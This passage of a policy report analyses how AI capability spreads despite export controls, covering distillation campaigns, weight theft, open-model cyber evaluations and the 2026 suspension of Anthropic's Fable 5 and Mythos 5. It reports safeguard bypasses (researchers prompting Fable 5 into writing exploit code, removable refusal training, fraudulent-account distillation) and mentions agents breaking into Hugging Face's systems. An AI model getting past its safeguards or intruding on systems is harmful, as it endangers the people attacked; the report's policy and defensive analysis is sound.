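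Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that "we will comply" and that the trade ministry was in talks with Washington (*Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, The Straits Times). He played down the likely damage, saying that Western companies dominate Malaysia's large data centers and use them mainly for their own needs. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. That case assumes that data centers are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

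## Model weights and methods that spread without chips

The rules on shipments, locations and rentals govern chips. A developer can also gain capability from information that someone else paid to produce, such as a published method, a file of model weights or a large collection of another model's answers.

### Published methods and open weights

A developer that publishes a result shows its competitors what is possible, even when it leaves out the details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power.

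Copying a method still takes time and chips, because the copier has to work out what the original developer left unsaid and then train a model. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Leading companies also read their competitors' papers, so published methods help them too.

Releasing the weights spares the recipient all this work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes four bits, the file is 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the model. BIS allows a data center to rent roughly 760 to Chinese companies without a licence. Chip controls can make such a model harder to train, but they do little to stop someone from running a copy.

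The developer also gives up control of how people use the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring users and banning abusers both require control over access. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

### Distillation

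In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who secretly do this with a competitor's model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

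In June, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

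Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and the Chinese government called the American claims "unfounded accusations". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse, have not published their account records for others to check. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and corporate and government documents found that training on American models' output had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. This gives the accusations some independent support because it shows the practice is common, but it does not show that any particular company ran a secret campaign.

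The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough for an experiment with DeepSeek's R1 model. In that experiment, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent on a test of hard science questions, compared with R1's 71.5 percent. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent.

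Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to do it at scale. Reuters notes that distillation could also undercut the controls. Both can be true, since a developer that distills needs fewer chips than one that trains a model from scratch, but still needs many.

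Unlike a published method, a model's answers come from a service that its developer can restrict. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK says nobody has verified this with public technical evidence. If the sources are right, one company's defenses will do little to limit distillation unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

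### Theft of weights

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, but a thief who copies its weights gets the whole model at once. The best-known public cases are leaks of models that developers had already shared with outsiders. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

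In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centers to benefit China. Such documents describe methods that would help a competitor build a training system, but they are not a trained model.

The lack of a well-known theft is only weak evidence that weights are safe, because a spy agency would keep a theft secret and the developer might never notice it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and judged that companies could not yet withstand the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its weights, but it designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, who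 are less well equipped than the governments that chip controls are meant to hold back. BIS abolished its licence requirement for closed weights in November 2026, but that requirement would not have prevented theft.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how quickly capability spreads by the age of a closed model when an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5).

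Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

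UK AISI compares models on two kinds of cyber test of its own. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically trained beginner to ones for someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second kind, called a cyber range, is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long attack unaided. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the main range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months.

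| Measurement | Open models covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, cyber | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

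The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the cyber index behind that figure draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that a separate Lyptus Research study used 291 tasks and put the cyber lag at about 5.7 months.

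All of these figures suggest a lag of months rather than years, but they do not establish a trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly while UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, and Epoch AI's later cyber estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's range.

The true gap in general capability may be larger than Epoch AI's figure. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks than closed developers do. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also leave some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders cannot score them. UK AISI's estimate, by contrast, probably overstates the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

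### The assessment of Kimi K3

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on several important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

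A week after the release, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published less dramatic cyber results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and scores how far it gets toward a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

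The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Anyone who downloads it gets the capability the institutes measured. The institutes tested the closed models with safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on.

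If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI estimated that a full run by GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000, although Kimi K3's price may differ. On a real network, failed attempts could alert defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

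The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did meaningfully better than GLM-5.2 on a set of challenges that GLM-5.2 had failed entirely, but it had no verified successes on a harder set. Overall, the results do not contradict Amodei's estimate of a six-to-twelve-month gap, but they show that an open model can now sometimes complete a long attack on a weakly defended network.

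### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to control something that anyone can copy. Until 1996, American export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker would have to try. From 1992, officials quickly approved products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

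This limit eroded in the same way as the supercomputer limits. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. By then the government had moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export list and was offering companies two years of 56-bit exports if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

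Programmers also got around the controls by publishing code. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. MIT Press used this exemption to publish PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed code.

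Karn sued and lost in a lower court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, also sued, arguing that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed and ruled that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained that speech, but the court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger. These cases are an uncertain guide for model weights, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read weights that way.

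The government had already given up most of the controls. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying officials.

American export controls did not keep strong encryption from determined foreigners. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But the controls did delay its use by ordinary people. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2001) that they slowed its spread in mass-market products, even inside the United States, because many companies did not want to maintain separate domestic and export versions. For several years, American intelligence agencies could read much foreign traffic more easily, but everyone else had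 weaker protection. Some of that weakness remained long after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use weak 1990s keys that software still supported.

A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, but a leading AI model also requires an enormous training run. A government therefore has a better chance of delaying the spread of a model than of an encryption method, as long as nobody releases or steals the weights. After a release, it has as little power to stop the spread as it had with the encryption program PGP.

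### Restricting open models

Another difficulty with a rule against releasing powerful open models is that the leading ones in the 2026 cyber tests came from Chinese companies. The US government could stop an American company from publishing its weights, but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot could keep publishing theirs.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights could make matters worse. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to run AI on their own machines. Without that option or a supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or choose suppliers outside Western regulation. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries keep open models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones. Price also gives users a reason to choose open models.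 Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

Gomes's evidence is indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total risk. A rule that stops most people from getting a dangerous model may still be worth having, even if it drives a few to a worse supplier. His argument is strongest when an equally capable Chinese model is already available, because an American restriction would then do little more than change which supplier people use.

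Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The article adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly does not cover open ones.

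### Using the delay

Even if capability spreads within months, controls may still be useful if members use the time they gain. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make part of this case in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the chips it already has.

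Because the largest developers benefit too, they will probably still be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should learn about dangerous capabilities from these developers early and prepare before those capabilities spread. This approach depends on the developers testing their models well and reporting what they find. It also doesn't protect against a leading developer that is itself careless or hostile.

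In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member, argues that permanently denying access to a capability would require ever more intrusive controls as models become cheaper to train. Governments would eventually have to supervise ordinary computers. She would instead judge policy by the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. UK AISI similarly describes the lag between frontier and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

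The value of a buffer depends on how long defenders need to prepare. They can repair a software flaw in weeks, but a new vaccine or a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA may take years to put in place. A buffer of a few months could therefore be useful against cyber attacks but nearly worthless against a biological weapon.

### A deadline of four to seven months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models. If open models had matched it after four to seven months, they would have done so between 7 August and 7 November.

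Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the repair. Applied to a flaw that defenders found with Mythos Preview on the first day, the full allowance gives this calendar:

| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Event |
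|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Defenders find the flaw and report it |
| 6 July | 90 | The software company releases a repair |
| 5 August | 120 | Users have had a month to install it |
| 7 August | 122 | Open models catch up, if the lag is four months |
| 7 November | 214 | Open models catch up, if the lag is seven months |

With a four-month lag, defenders could use the full allowance only for flaws they found in the first two days. With a seven-month lag, they would have about three months to search. They would have to finish several jobs before the open models caught up:

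- search the most important software with the closed model, which requires access to it
- write repairs and test that they do not break anything
- get users to install the repairs, including hospitals and factories that rarely update their equipment
- isolate or replace equipment that nobody can repair
- prepare to detect and recover from attacks on the flaws they missed.

The repairs also create a risk, because anyone can read a repair to open-source software once programmers add it to the public code, which may be weeks before users receive the update. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers with an open model can start from the repair instead of finding the flaw themselves, so defenders also need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering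 it.

An average lag is also a poor guide to when a particular capability will arrive. UK AISI described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps it had seen, and warned that its four-to-seven-month figure does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mythos Preview had been announced about that long before, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 had matched it. A hospital making plans in November would still have had to assume that it had no time left.

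## Granting and withdrawing access to the models themselves

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. A closed model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can tighten the hospital's terms or end its service at any time.

### What the provider controls

The provider of a hosted model can require users to have an account, offer different customers different functions, record their queries, and cut off access within minutes, whereas a chip keeps working for whoever holds it.

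Anthropic used most of these powers when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help an attacker. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations doing defensive security work.

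Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Monitoring matters because filters sometimes fail. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. But the provider can notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

Providers are weaker at verifying who their customers are. Anthropic's complaint about distillation involved some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Providers also cannot take back an answer, so a customer who has used a model to find a software flaw still knows about it after losing the account.

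### The order of 12 June

Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

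Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms.

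Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

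If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept little from attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have feared that one bypass would lead to worse ones. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

### The return of the two models

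| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | A small number of vetted partners | The public |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed organizations for Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved US organizations | No customers |
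| 30 June | Lutnick ends the licence requirement for both | The approved US organizations | No customers until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The approved US organizations | The public, with a stricter filter |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June had an annex naming the approved organizations, of which there were over 100 (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). The letter let them and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and it let Anthropic's foreign employees return to work on the model. Anthropic said the approved organizations "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

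Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. *Fable is Back*, a newsletter article by Alberto, quotes excerpts from his letter that set out the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change".

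Anthropic published its own, more detailed promises to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell officials about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless programming requests, which go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

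These terms resemble those Washington offers foreign chip buyers, except that here an American supplier made security commitments to its own government in return for permission to sell.

Foreign institutions still had to wait for access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it would continue to coordinate with the government on admitting other partners, both American and foreign, so officials still influenced the decision. Applicants in such an arrangement have nothing to appeal against, because no agency has formally refused them.

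### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that particular transactions need a licence. The department does not have to publish the letter or consult the public. Kessler said the department also did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Such letters usually concern particular foreign customers with possible links to weapons programmes, and Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

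The order cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That regulation applies to specified countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadian and French citizens.

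A more basic doubt is whether answering a foreigner's query counts as an export at all. American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Mayer Brown notes that the order fits badly with BIS's earlier advice that running software remotely is not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the government could make, that distillation makes access a slow transfer of the technology. The essay draws a close parallel to ordinary software, where a programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code, the version people write, from object code, the version a computer runs. But BIS excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation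 should not make access to a model one.

Another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology. This would fit if the model wrote out information needed to make a controlled item, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal weakness may matter less than it seems, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to comply first and let someone else sue.

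BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access did not resolve the question, because its legal theory concerns hardware that has already gone abroad and is hard to apply to a model whose weights have stayed on a server in the United States.

### Review before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already set up a voluntary alternative. Developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler called this the current framework and expected more rules to follow. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not cooperate. The process is voluntary in a narrow sense, since a company that stays out risks a letter like Anthropic's.

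OpenAI cooperated, releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked for the limit. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step toward a repeatable process. According to Axios, it had also complained that the government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

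Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that major policy is now made in private letters to individual companies rather than in rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, although it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. A published rule would also help developers plan. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and list models that have them in a temporary category of the control list.

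### Who gets the strongest versions

The developers had begun vetting customers before the government intervened. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organizations in several industries could use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose the members until June, but after the order, the Commerce Secretary approved the list of American organizations that could return.

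OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said at release that it planned to widen access, with less restrictive cyber safeguards, through its Daybreak programme.

Anthropic has explained the purpose of Glasswing more fully than its rules. Members are supposed to use Mythos for defense, but the company did not set out in its June posts what an applicant must prove, what a member signs, or what happens to a member that misuses the model or shares its account. Lutnick can change the approved list, so members can be removed, but he published no grounds for removal. An outsider could not tell from these documents whether a removed member had broken a rule or lost favor.

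Anthropic has been more specific about technical breaches. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the result into an attack
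- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Government testers could check such scores, and probably should, since a developer has an interest in rating its own failures as minor.

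### A head start for some defenders

The best argument for vetted access is that it lets defenders start work before open models catch up, which would take four to seven months if Mythos 5 follows the pattern of earlier models.

The June order cut American partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, or 7 to 11 percent of that time. European defenders lost much more. Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, in late May, and the two sides spent months negotiating its type and scope. The American restrictions complicated the talks. When the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, 93 days had passed since the model's release, and roughly one to four months of the period remained.

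ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Neither did UK AISI, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. Attackers can also target organizations that are not on the approved list, so a flaw that an American utility repaired in June might still have been open in a European one.

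Vetting also stops working once somebody steals the weights or releases an equally capable open model.

### Private gatekeepers

Reddie objects that this kind of control turns companies into gatekeepers for strategic technology. They have to judge customers' intentions and step in when something looks wrong, though doing so may conflict with their commercial interests. A company could favor a large customer over a small hospital that needs the model more, or refuse access to a security researcher who might embarrass it.

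Companies and the government now make some decisions about access together. Officials can correct a company's commercial bias, but they have diplomatic and political interests of their own. A foreign agency that is denied access may not know whether the company or the government refused it.

Monitoring is another difficulty for foreign members. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observe that a state at the center of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. A foreign government that uses an American service to look for security flaws in its own systems may be showing the provider where those flaws are. The records that help a provider catch attackers could therefore discourage the allied agencies with the most to protect from using the service.

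### Guarantees and the power to revoke

In response to the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A June 2026 presidential memorandum similarly directs American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate guarantees of access, modelled on agreements that secure supplies of energy and military equipment. Each of the four elements they list would leave the American government some power to withdraw a model.

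| Element of a guarantee | What happened in June 2026 | Power the government would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for a restriction | Lutnick gave no reasons | To suspend access on any published ground |
| Consultation in advance | The order took effect on the day Anthropic received it | To suspend access after notice, or at once in a defined emergency |
| Exemptions for allies | The first exemptions went to American organizations | To cut off everyone else, and any exempt body that misuses the model |
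| Remedies | Customers usually had no contractual claim | To suspend access and accept the cost |

A supplier can both promise access and threaten to withdraw it if the threat depends on the customer's conduct. Customers then have a reason to guard their accounts and report misuse, because doing so protects their access. They lose that reason if the supplier may cut them off anyway. The June order applied to customers who had broken no commitment, so it gave them no reason to behave better, only a reason to depend less on the product.

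An emergency that no customer caused, such as a newly discovered bypass, is the hard case, because advance notice could prompt attackers to use the technique while it still worked. A narrower suspension might avoid this problem. For a few days, vetted defenders would keep the full model, while the provider sent other customers' cyber requests to a weaker one and left their other uses alone. Officials would not need to know anyone's nationality. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have done this on the evening of 12 June, because the bypass worked by getting cyber work past its filter, but a provider could prepare such a switch in advance.

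Exemptions for allies would also be quicker to apply if they were drawn up in advance. Lutnick needed two weeks to produce a list of American organizations. With a standing list of allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams, which Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend, he could exempt them in the same letter that cut off everyone else.

Making such a promise believable is harder. An assurance signed by American diplomats would not necessarily bind the Commerce Department, which issued the June order without the State Department's formal approval. Congress could change that by requiring published grounds for any worldwide restriction and a review within a short deadline before the restriction could continue. But even a law would leave room for exceptions, and an ally would expect the government to use them in a serious crisis, when the ally would most need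 the model.

Only a copy of the weights on the ally's own servers would remove that doubt. But Washington could then no longer switch the model off, and spies would have another place to steal it from. If Washington keeps the power to revoke access, any guarantee it gives is a promise about how it will use that power. Such a promise can protect an ally from a hasty order or a bargaining tactic, but not from a deliberate decision to cut it off.

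Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, and Kessler's remark to Congress supports them. They are answering the objection that June was an aberration, since Fable 5 was back within three weeks and the developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. A guarantee would still be worth having for an allied government, because most disputes are likely to be smaller than a break with Washington. But the government would also need a second model that it can run on its own machines, and it would have to test switching to that model before it needed to switch.

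## Keeping suppliers and partners inside the arrangement

A government with a second AI model ready to run has less to fear from losing the first, and less reason to accept conditions on it. The same is true of a chip buyer with a second supplier. Washington can demand security commitments in return for AI chips only while no other seller offers a good enough alternative without those commitments. It also has to keep its own rules stable, because buyers will promise less if they expect the terms to change.

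A rough calculation shows how the two conditions interact. Let A be the value of American chips to a buyer, R the value of a rival's chips, C the cost of the commitments, and p the chance, as the buyer sees it, that Washington will let the supply continue. If a buyer that loses its supply gets nothing, it will accept the American terms when:

p × A − C > R

With A at 100, C at 20 and p at 0.9, the rival's chips would have to be worth 70 to win the buyer over. If policy reversals in Washington lower p to 0.6, chips worth 40 are enough, so a rival can gain customers without improving its product.

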